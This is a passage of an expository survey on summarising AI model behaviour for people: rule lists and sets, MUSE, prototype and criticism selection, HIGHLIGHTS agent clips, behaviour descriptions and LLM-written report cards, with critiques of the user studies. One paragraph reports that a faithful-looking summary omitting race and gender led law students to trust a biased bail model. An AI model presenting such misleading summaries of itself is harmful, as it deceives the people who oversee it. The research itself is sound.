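| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

The standard errors were 1 to 2 percentage points for the true-or-false answers and 6 for the descriptions, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The times and lengths for descriptions of the list are less certain because, if half the students saw the list, fewer than ten of their descriptions were correct.

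The students' mistakes fit the theory. Those with the list often forgot the negations implied by earlier rules. Some described one disease in terms of another, writing, for example, that a patient without a diagnosis of lung cancer probably has depression. Students with the set made simpler errors, such as describing only one of several rules for a disease or leaving out a condition.

However, the two groups read different rules from different algorithms, so the study did not isolate the effect of ordering. The tasks also suited decision sets. Someone with a patient's complete record can read a list from the top and stop at the first rule that fits, without thinking about negations. But the true-or-false questions gave only a few symptoms, so a student with the list had to consider whether an unmentioned symptom might trigger an earlier rule. Describing everyone with a given disease requires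 even more of this reasoning. People might do much better with lists in forward simulation, where they see the whole case.

### MUSE divides the cases into regions first

In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) adapted decision sets to describe a separate model that nobody can read. They call their method MUSE, for Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations. Its rules have two levels. An outer condition defines a region of inputs, and the rules inside it describe what the model does there. A version for the bank could define the regions by time in the job.

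| Region | Rules within the region |
|---|---|
| Under two years in the job | Debt payments above 40% of income: refuse |
| | Income below $40,000: refuse |
| | Debt payments of 40% or less, income of $40,000 or more: approve |
| Two years or more in the job | Debt payments above 40% of income: refuse |
| | Debt payments of 40% or less, income of $40,000 or more: approve |

This arrangement keeps the logic of the bank's original summary but makes it easy to compare new and established employees. A low income by itself leads to refusal only for people who are new in their jobs. The table still has no rule for established employees with low incomes and light debts.

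Users can choose the features that define the regions. A doctor might want to know how a model's diagnoses of depression vary with exercise and smoking. MUSE then considers only outer conditions that involve those two features, and a term in its score penalises inner rules that use them again. If the user chooses no features, the algorithm picks the regions itself. The rest of the score resembles the one from 2016, except that it penalises disagreement with the model instead of with the true outcomes. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues also set limits of 20 rules, 7 conditions in any one part of a rule and 5 regions. With these extra constraints, the algorithm's guaranteed score falls to about 1/5 of the best possible score.

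Three small studies tested MUSE, using summaries of a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression. In the first, 33 people each saw a summary from one of three methods and answered five questions. One question asked whether the network was certain to label a 65-year-old woman "healthy", and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with customised summaries. For a question about a patient who smokes and does not exercise, for example, the summary grouped patients by smoking and exercise.

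| Summary | Answers correct | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Decision set (2016 method) | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The differences in accuracy amount to very few answers. If 11 people saw each kind of summary, each group gave 55 answers, and the MUSE group got about three more right than the group with the ordinary decision set. The differences in time are larger and probably matter more. But the measured advantage of customisation may be an upper limit, because the researchers supplied regions that matched the question, while a real user would have to know which features to ask for.

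The third study compared MUSE with LIME. The researchers had planned to ask the same kind of questions, but in preliminary discussions people found them almost impossible to answer with LIME, because its formulas don't state which cases they cover. Instead, 12 people looked at both kinds of explanation and said which they would prefer to use for such questions. All 12 chose MUSE. This is hardly surprising, since the questions were about whole groups of patients, and it does not show which method would help a doctor with one patient.

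### Knowing the rules and knowing the model

The more serious limitation of the MUSE studies is that they tested whether people understood the summary rather than the neural network. The researchers marked answers as right or wrong according to the "decision logic encoded by the explanation". If the summary implied that a patient was healthy but the network's diagnosis was depression, a participant who answered "healthy" would have been marked right. MUSE's summaries with ten conditions per rule agreed with this network on about 80% of cases, so someone who had mastered such a summary would still mispredict the network's diagnosis for about one patient in five.

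A summary with near-perfect fidelity can still mislead readers. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) measured 41 law students' trust in a bail model that used race and gender. Of those who saw a summary that left out both but had 98.2% fidelity, 88% trusted the model, compared with 9.1% of those who saw its real rules.

One reply is to let the rules make the decisions, which makes it fair to score answers against them. The 2016 study did this by using the decision set as the classifier. This reduces accuracy somewhat. When Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their decision sets with an ensemble of 50 trees on bail, school and medical records, the decision sets scored 1.5 to 3 points lower on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

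This reply is weaker if the rules leave many cases to the default. In the 2016 experiments, the default or the tie-breaking procedure decided 14% to 22% of cases. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, found much lower coverage when they ran the 2016 method on 12 other datasets, where its rules covered an average of only 35% of the test cases. Tuning may partly explain the difference, since the original researchers chose their weights to keep coverage high. Antony and colleagues propose algorithms that maximise coverage directly, within limits on the number, length, accuracy and overlap of the rules, and report more than 2.5 times the coverage.

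How much low coverage matters depends on what the reader needs. A clerk who knows that the bank approves everyone whom no rule mentions can predict those approvals perfectly, but no one at the bank can say what makes these applicants good borrowers. Low coverage is worse if the rules are only a surrogate for a more complex model, because that model may treat uncovered applicants differently from one another, and the default is only a guess about what it will do.

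### A test against the model's own predictions

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) scored people's answers against the model's. The researchers trained small neural networks to classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. They summarised each network with a decision tree two or three levels deep. Each path through the tree is a rule, and every case follows exactly one path, so the rules cover every case and never conflict. Some participants saw the tree, while others saw a linear formula for the whole network, with one weight per feature, or a mixture of the two formats. The experiment had 340 participants, after another 300 people failed a short comprehension test.

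Participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases, sometimes with the summary in view and sometimes from memory, and learned the correct answer each time. The researchers chose the cases so that the summary agreed with the network on 90% of them and guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct predictions with the decision tree | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in view | 78.7% | 74.8% |
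| From memory | 63.9% | 63.9% |

Someone who followed the tree without error would have scored 90%. People who could see the tree scored 11 to 15 points lower, so they lost at least as much accuracy through their own reading errors as through the tree's imperfect fidelity. They did much worse from memory. Rawshan and colleagues had learned how this happens from earlier interviews with 24 students. People follow the remembered tree from the top, then forget which feature comes next or compare a value with the wrong threshold. People who saw the linear formula did not do significantly worse from memory, and with the wine data they correctly predicted 72.3% of outputs that way. But with the mushroom data and the summary in view, people predicted better with the tree (78.7%) than with the formula (65.6%), perhaps because the features in that data have less linear effects.

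Every group in the experiment had a summary, and participants saw the network's answer after each case. Some of the 63.9% score from memory may therefore reflect what they learned from the answers rather than from the tree. But the results suggest that a clerk should keep the rules at hand instead of memorizing them.

Participants also tried to change the network's output by altering one feature. On the wine data, people who had learned the tree succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the linear formula. On the mushroom data, success rates did not differ significantly between the formats. People with the tree made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past a threshold they remembered, and the network's real boundary was often somewhere else. Similarly, a clerk who relied on the bank's first rule might tell Maria to cut her debt payments to 39% of her income,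 when the model would not approve her until they fell to about 37%.

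## The case for showing chosen examples of behaviour

Rules work for the bank's model because its three features have names. An image classifier receives thousands of pixel values, and nobody could use a rule that began "if pixel 4,018 is brighter than pixel 377". Positions in a video game are almost as hard to describe in rules. Supporters of example-based summaries would instead show people a few inputs and what the model did with each, and let them find the pattern themselves.

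Advocates of showing chosen examples argue that it suits the way people think. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, cite research suggesting that people, including firefighters, make complex decisions by reasoning from cases. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare a good selection of examples to the highlight videos that scouting agencies make of athletes. Someone who wants to know how a self-driving car behaves should not have to watch it sit in traffic for an hour. A few minutes of well-chosen examples could stand for thousands of cases, but the difficulty is deciding which ones to show.

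### Typical cases and the ones they leave out

People tend to overgeneralise from typical cases. Kim and colleagues argue that typical cases alone rarely convey a complex set of data. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, first picks typical cases, or prototypes, and then "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

The algorithm needs a similarity score *k* for every pair of cases. It looks for a small set of prototypes that resembles the whole collection, and it measures the mismatch between the two with a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. For *m* prototypes *z* and *n* cases *x*, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) gives the formula as

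$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i,x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, so near-duplicates increase the mismatch. The second term reduces the mismatch when the prototypes resemble many of the cases. The third depends only on the data.

Suppose an image classifier labels ten photographs "spaniel". Six show a dog sitting, three show a dog running, and one shows a dog in a costume. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds one photograph at a time, choosing whichever leaves the smallest mismatch.

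| Candidate | Mismatch as first prototype | Mismatch as second | Mismatch as third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting dog | **0.26** | 0.26 | **0.02** |
| Running dog | 0.86 | **0.06** | 0.22 |
| Dog in costume | 1.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

It picks a sitting dog, a running dog and then another sitting dog. The prototypes now show the two common kinds in the same proportion as the collection, two to one, but they give no hint of the costume. To find criticisms, the algorithm compares each case's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on the method with the same title as the original paper, writes the difference as

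$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x,x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} k(x,z_j).$$

This comes to −0.07 for a sitting dog, −0.03 for a running dog and 0.10 for the dog in the costume. The costume photograph is furthest from zero, so the algorithm chooses it as the criticism. An extra term keeps the algorithm from choosing nearly identical criticisms. On real photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in costumes, dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture.

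If the score has diminishing returns and never falls when the algorithm adds a prototype, this one-at-a-time search achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible reduction in the mismatch. But the proof that MMD-critic's score has these properties requires different cases to have almost no similarity. For ten photographs, the similarity between any two could be at most 1/1,177 of a photograph's similarity to itself, and this limit shrinks roughly with the cube of the number of cases. The spaniel example breaks this condition, as would many sensible measures of similarity.

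Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study, which Jitkrittum reproduces. Four participants saw examples of six animal groups, such as red fox and kit fox, then sorted new photographs into those groups. Every participant worked with all four kinds of example.

| Examples shown | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
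| 100 images of every species | 56% | 1.86 |

Seeing every image took longest and helped no more than seeing a few random ones, which supports showing a selection. The evidence for criticisms is much weaker. The participants gave 72 scored answers, or about 18 for each kind of example if they divided evenly, so the gap between the first two rows is about two answers. One reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, noted that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. Another wanted a comparison with existing methods for finding outliers.

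The participants also predicted an animal's true group, not the label a model would give it. MMD-critic summarises a dataset, and it describes a model only if the analyst involves the model, for instance by running the algorithm on the photographs that the model labels "spaniel". *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) used the model to select examples, by making tiny changes to images that were meant to cause a mistake. Its prototypes were images that the classifier still got right after ten rounds of such changes, and its criticisms were images that it got wrong after one. This selection outperformed MMD-critic in the study's comparison.

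### Explained cases that cover the important features

An example can come with an explanation of the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, also wrote an algorithm called SP-LIME to decide which explained cases a person with limited patience should see. It computes a LIME explanation for every case and records the size of feature *j*'s weight in case *i* as *W<sub>ij</sub>*. A feature's importance *I<sub>j</sub>* grows with its total weight over all the cases, and a selection *V* scores the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of its explanations:

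$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

Suppose another model at the bank sorts letters into complaints and other letters. An analyst explains how the model sorted five letters, and for simplicity each word has a weight of 1 or 0.

| Word | Letters whose explanation includes it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.00 |
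| late | 1, 2 | 1.41 |
| fee | 2, 3 | 1.41 |
| regards | 5 | 1.00 |
| branch | 5 | 1.00 |

Letter 2 covers three words and scores 4.83, more than any other, so SP-LIME picks it first. Letters 1, 3 and 4 would then add nothing, while letter 5 would add 2.00, so SP-LIME picks letter 5 second. Together the two letters cover every word, and letter 5 reveals that the model relies partly on "regards", which has little to do with complaints. SP-LIME's search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, without the conditions that MMD-critic needs.

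However, the score ignores whether a weight is positive or negative. If "not" pushes one film review towards a positive verdict and another towards a negative one, SP-LIME treats the second review as a repetition. It could therefore leave out the example that would stop a reader from misapplying the first explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with two versions of their newsgroup classifier, the original and one trained after they had removed many misleading words. Someone choosing between them by accuracy on held-out posts would have picked the original, which scored 94.0%, compared with 88.6% for the cleaned version. But on 1,638 web pages about Christianity or atheism, the cleaned version did better, scoring 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original.

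The researchers showed six posts, with both classifiers' explanations side by side, to people who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each condition had 100 participants. People were good at picking the better classifier with every kind of explanation in the study, but they did much better when the algorithm chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

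In another test, people tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explained posts, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a further round produced 250 classifiers. Each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work across the three rounds, and accuracy on the web pages improved greatly. Accuracy rose more when SP-LIME chose the posts than when they were picked at random, and people also removed more words with SP-LIME, an average of 200 compared with 157.

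These are good results for choosing and repairing a model. They don't show that people could predict its outputs, because participants only had to recognise that a word like "Posting" was a bad reason for a decision about religion.

### Moments when the agent's choice matters

Most of what a game-playing agent does is uneventful, so Amir and Amir look for the moments when its choice makes the most difference. Their method, HIGHLIGHTS, works with agents that learn by trial and error and estimate how much future reward each available action would bring. This estimate is the action's Q-value. The importance of a situation, or state, *s* is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

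$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Missing an ordinary turn matters little if the car can take the next one and reach the same place just as quickly, but missing a motorway exit matters more.

Amir and Amir used a version of Pacman, in which the player collects pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating a power pellet lets the player eat the ghosts for a while. Suppose HIGHLIGHTS has room for two clips and meets these moments in different games:

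| Moment, in order | Best Q-value | Worst Q-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ghost two steps away, in a corner | 1,950 | 550 | 1,400 |
| 2. Power pellet within reach, ghosts closing in | 2,300 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 3. Empty corridor | 1,800 | 1,780 | 20 |
| 4. Ghost one step away, in the same corner | 1,900 | 400 | 1,500 |

It keeps the first two and leaves out the corridor. When the fourth comes along, it discards its least important clip, the one with the power pellet, so the viewer sees two nearly identical escapes. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment only with the most similar one already in the summary, so the fourth replaces the first and the power pellet stays.

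Every summary in the experiments had five 40-step clips. The HIGHLIGHTS clips came from 50 simulated games and included ten steps after the important moment. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents whenever they chose the better agent.

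The first experiment had 40 participants. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the two agents with more experience. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, apparently because it took early risks that made it look reckless.

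In the second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair of agents. For the hardest pair, the two less experienced agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often mentioned that the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent showed a ghost catching the agent.

People's confidence did not match their accuracy well. When participants in the first experiment compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more certain. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers thought a short summary was enough because they did not know what it had left out.

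HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own Q-values to identify important situations. An agent that hasn't learned to avoid ghosts may give every move near one a similar Q-value, so the summary could omit the situations where the agent is most likely to fail. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and propose combining the importance values of several agents. They also note that the worst action is a poor reference point if the agent would never consider it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) added bars for the agent's separate rewards to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and measured importance by the gap between the best and second-best actions instead.

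### Important moments are not typical ones

A viewer who sees only narrow escapes may learn how an agent behaves in a crisis but still mispredict what it does the rest of the time. Suppose an agent spends 95% of its steps in quiet corridors and 5% near ghosts. A viewer who watched important moments predicts 90% of its moves near ghosts but only 50% of those in quiet corridors, or 52% overall. One who watched random clips predicts 50% of the moves near ghosts and 75% of those in quiet corridors, or 74% overall. The second viewer would score higher on a forward simulation test of ordinary play, but the first might still be the better supervisor if the only serious mistakes happen near ghosts.

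The Pacman experiments cannot settle which viewer is better off in practice, because participants judged which agent was better and did not predict what an agent would do next. Amir and Amir accept part of the objection. Their participants sometimes justified a choice by pointing to a single event, and a clip of a ghost catching Pacman does not show whether this happens in every game or one in fifty. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Most of each clip comes before the important moment, so the clips do contain some routine play, but only the kind that leads to trouble.

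Choosing states by importance can also mislead people who are comparing agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that the same states may be important for two agents that act alike in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries look similar even though one agent is much better overall. It proposes showing states in which the agents disagree. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used several criteria besides importance, and its user study found that some were better than others at indicating when an agent might need help.

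But typical behaviour can be hard to choose for a team of agents. In a study with 20 participants, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two summaries of a team's behaviour. One highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. According to the study, these sequences may not combine into anything the team is likely to do, even though each is typical of one agent. Participants rated the other summary, which the researchers had designed for teams, as slightly more complete but not significantly better in other respects.

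As a compromise, a summary of an agent could show ordinary play and emergencies separately, with the frequency of each, much as MMD-critic separates prototypes from criticisms. SP-LIME's selections would need similar labels, since half of those in the example above came from a group that makes up a fifth of the letters.

### How people extrapolate from a selection

A person who has seen a dozen examples still has to work out what the agent will do in the next situation. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) considered two ways of doing this in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. The person can find the most similar situation in the summary and assume the agent will do the same again, or infer the agent's goal and work out which action would serve it. The corresponding computer methods are imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

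The best examples may differ between the two. A copier needs situations similar to the ones that will come up later, while someone inferring a goal needs examples that rule out other goals. Lage and colleagues therefore choose the summary *T* of *k* examples that solves

$$\max_{T} \; \rho\bigl(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\bigr) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k.$$

Here π* is the agent's real policy, meaning its action in every state, and *M* is the method the viewer is assumed to use to extrapolate from the summary. The policy that *M* reconstructs from the summary is π̂, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. In computer simulations, a summary usually worked much better when the simulated viewer extrapolated with the same *M* used to select it.

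Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions in nine new situations while they could still see the summary. In one task, the agent chose among four HIV treatments based on six blood measurements, with the names disguised. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

| Correct predictions | HIV treatment | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| People with the summary for copying | 45% | 38% |
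| People with the summary for inferring goals | 33% | 37% |
| Simulated viewers with a matching summary | 67–78% | 78–100% |
| Guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary designed for copying similar cases matched this approach and worked better. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who copied. But the choice of summary made no significant difference, even among people who inferred goals.

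A designer cannot assume that everyone extrapolates in the same way, even on the same task. People also used features that the selection methods did not account for. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it responded only to tile colours. Others matched the overall shapes of the bar graphs that displayed the blood measurements. These habits may help explain why people did far worse than the simulated viewers. Even with the better summary, they were wrong about more than half of the agent's actions.

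Researchers still build assumptions about viewers into their methods. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) trains a separate learner on each candidate summary and checks how well it estimates the agent's Q-values in other situations, based on the hypothesis that human viewers learn in a similar way. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, 2025) instead chooses examples by estimating what a viewer would come to believe about the agent's rewards. Lage and colleagues' results suggest that the first assumption would suit the HIV task better, while the second would suit the grid task better.

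Another possibility is to extrapolate for the viewer. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had the language model GPT-4 Turbo write a summary of an agent from text logs of 50 attempts at a task. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a study of 192 people. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. One headed efficiently for its goal, one could see only nearby squares, and one acted at random. About three quarters of participants preferred the text, and some complained that the clips left them to interpret what they saw. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three short videos of agents, they did not do significantly better with either format for any agent.

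A clip also has the advantage of showing something the agent actually did. Six experts checked the points in the written summaries, giving half marks for partial matches, and the average score was 82%. One summary included the statement that the agent frequently looked for walls in its path, which all the experts who checked that summary rejected.

Users could also choose the clips themselves. Amir and Amir suggested letting people explore an agent's behaviour in situations that interest them, and researchers later built such a tool, ASQ-IT. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, report that ASQ-IT helped people identify faulty behaviour. They plan a benchmark in which an AI coding agent can use an explanation method any number of times while repairing a deliberately broken game-playing or control agent. The benchmark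 will include a condition with no explanation method, so it could show whether chosen examples help beyond inspecting the code and running experiments. Rachum and colleagues caution that a method that helps an AI make repairs may not help a person as much.

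## The case for written descriptions of where a system does well or badly

Ruth, who noticed that the bank's model does badly on seasonal workers, could write, "The model's decisions on seasonal workers are wrong 40% of the time." A colleague who read that would know which files need a second opinion. Supporters of behaviour descriptions argue that users need this information most, because someone deciding whether to rely on an output has to judge whether it is likely to be right. The model's logic helps only if the user can work out from it where the model goes wrong, and the people who overlooked the apartment with three bathrooms failed to do so even though they had the whole formula.

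*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* distinguishes explanations, which describe why a model produces an output, from behaviour descriptions, which describe what outputs it tends to produce. Cabrera, Perer and Hong want each description to be simple, to concern a common or serious problem, and to include what readers should do about it. They say developers can't always just fix a known failure, because the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find, and repairing one failure in a neural network often causes others. A description lets people work around the failure in the meantime.

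### Warnings about two weak spots

The three researchers recruited 225 crowd workers. Some judged whether hotel reviews were fake, some classified satellite images and some identified birds. Each person labelled 30 items, either alone, with an AI's suggestions, or with both the suggestions and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The AI was simulated and had deliberate weaknesses. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another. For the reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. People given the descriptions saw a sentence beside each of the ten weak-group items, stating the AI's accuracy or the mistake it often made.

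In the review and bird tasks, people with descriptions scored higher than people working alone. But people with descriptions did not score significantly higher overall in any task than people who had the AI without descriptions, the comparison that isolates the descriptions' effect. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time on their own, so the AI could do little to improve their accuracy.

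Cabrera and colleagues had expected descriptions to help people catch the AI's errors. This clearly happened in only one of the six weak groups, two similar species of woodpecker. The AI's suggestions made people worse at telling the woodpeckers apart, and the description reversed that effect. The researchers attribute more of the overall gain to the 20 ordinary items, where people with descriptions tended to follow the AI more. They suggest that an AI seems more reliable to people who know which groups its errors fall into. This is only a tendency, since the study reports no significant difference on those items either between having descriptions and having the AI alone.

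The review results are odd because the task had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right about one review in five, the opposite answer is right about the other four. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the groups where it did badly would have labelled 26 of the 30 correctly (87%). The AI alone got 73%, and people with descriptions averaged less than that. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. If so, telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them an accuracy figure.

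### Finding the weak regions and teaching them

With a real model, someone has to find the weaknesses first. In an earlier study, Mozannar and two co-authors asked participants to describe the regions where an AI failed. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed better at the task. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses an algorithm called IntegrAI to find the regions and write the descriptions. People learn the resulting rules in a training session, called onboarding, before they start work.

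The algorithm starts from a record of how people perform with and without the AI. It converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar lists. A region consists of all cases close enough to a central point:

$$\lVert w \circ (e - c) \rVert < \gamma$$

Here *e* is the case's embedding together with the AI's advice, *c* is the centre, γ is the radius, and *w* sets how much each number counts. Every region comes with one recommendation, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm looks for the region *N* where following the recommendation would most improve on people's existing habits:

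$$\text{gain}(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \bigl[\ell_i(\text{habit}) - \ell_i(\text{recommendation})\bigr]$$

In the simplest case, the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose people make 38 errors on 100 photographs of city streets when they use the AI as they please, but would make only 25 if they ignored it. The gain from the recommendation "ignore the AI" is 13. If people already ignore the AI there, the gain is zero however bad the AI is, so the training does not spend time on that region. The algorithm also avoids regions that are very small, very large, or too mixed for one recommendation.

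A language model then drafts a description of the region from captions of 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The algorithm finds the outside case that best matches the draft and the inside case that matches it worst, adds both to the examples, and has the model write a new draft. In one illustration, the region contained empty highways at night. The first draft did not mention that they were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the algorithm added the best-matching outside case, a busy city street at night, later drafts mentioned the lack of traffic.

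Onboarding begins with a card that shows the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on a few kinds of case. The person then takes a lesson on each region. In each lesson, they try one case with the AI's advice, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then see the region's description, the recommendation and more examples. They repeat any lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with the help of an object detector. In the other, they answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and GPT-3.5 gave them answers with one-sentence explanations.

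| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, after onboarding with examples but no descriptions | 80.4% | – |
| The same, after full onboarding, with recommendations shown during the task | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| The same, with recommendations but no onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |

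Onboarding improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement over people with the AI alone. It is less clear that the descriptions caused this improvement. People who practised on examples and got feedback, but saw no descriptions, scored only 2.2 points lower, and with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points, that gap could easily be due to chance. That group's examples also came from a different region-finding algorithm. Onboarding had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was already far better than the participants and its explanations often revealed its uncertainty.

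### Teaching people a language model's weaknesses

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons for this failure. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern to teach. They grouped test questions by existing labels, such as the exam subject, and counted a group as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They found such groups, including all five subjects in the mathematics exams.

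Another possibility was that the algorithm had given the 2023 participants poor descriptions of the patterns. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well generated descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). For GPT-3.5's mathematics errors, IntegrAI's descriptions averaged 2.4. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged 4.5.

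The original test may also have measured the wrong thing, because a person who knows that the AI is bad at statistics may still use its answer if they are no better at statistics themselves. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from 2023 and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating where the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large. But no control group judged the questions twice without reading the descriptions, so some of the improvement could have come from judging the questions a second time. A pilot with crowd workers failed because most of them misunderstood the task or did not take it seriously.

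### Report cards written by another model

The exam questions came with subject labels, but people can ask a language model almost anything, and its inputs have no fixed features, such as income or debt, on which to base a list of rules. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has one language model describe another in prose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a small batch of questions with the other model's answers, drafts a summary, and then does the same with the next batch. The algorithm adds each new draft to the existing card, or has Claude merge the two if the result would be too long. Summaries written from all the answers at once tended to be too general. A finished card has about ten entries. One entry describes a version of Llama 3 as having a solid grasp of Newton's laws but misidentifying the action-reaction pairs in the third law.

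Yang and colleagues score the cards in three ways. To test specificity, they give another language model two cards and two models' answers to three questions, and ask it to match each card to the right set of answers. Guessing would succeed half the time. The table compares using the cards with using a few sample answers instead, and with knowing only which model is better at the subject overall.

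| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Knowing which model is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting changes to its values | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the school subjects, ten paragraphs of detail improved the matching by at most three points over a single fact. The cards helped much more on the last two topics, which concern a model's attitudes rather than its knowledge. Sample answers helped even more than the cards on those topics, but mostly because models have recognisable turns of phrase. When the researchers removed the style from the answers, the cards helped more.

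To test faithfulness, the researchers had a language model compare cards in pairs and pick the more capable model, then checked whether the resulting ranking matched one based on actual answers. The cards' ranking matched better than the alternatives did. To test readability, they had 18 volunteers rate excerpts for clarity, relevance and informativeness, and the average ratings were above 4 out of 5. The volunteers could see a question and the model's answer while rating, and were not asked to predict anything.

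So language models did all the matching and ranking, and people only rated the cards. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used in place of human readers can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. The human ratings don't show whether the cards help people do these tasks, because readers may prefer one format without doing significantly better with it, as happened with Admoni and colleagues' written summaries of game-playing agents.

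A related method, *EvalTree* (2025), sorts benchmark questions into a tree of increasingly specific abilities and lists the branches where a model does poorly. It found weaknesses more precisely and completely than earlier methods, and training data chosen to address them improved the model more than data chosen in other ways. The weaknesses it lists can therefore help developers choose data, but users may still find them hard to recognise.

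### Asking the model to describe itself

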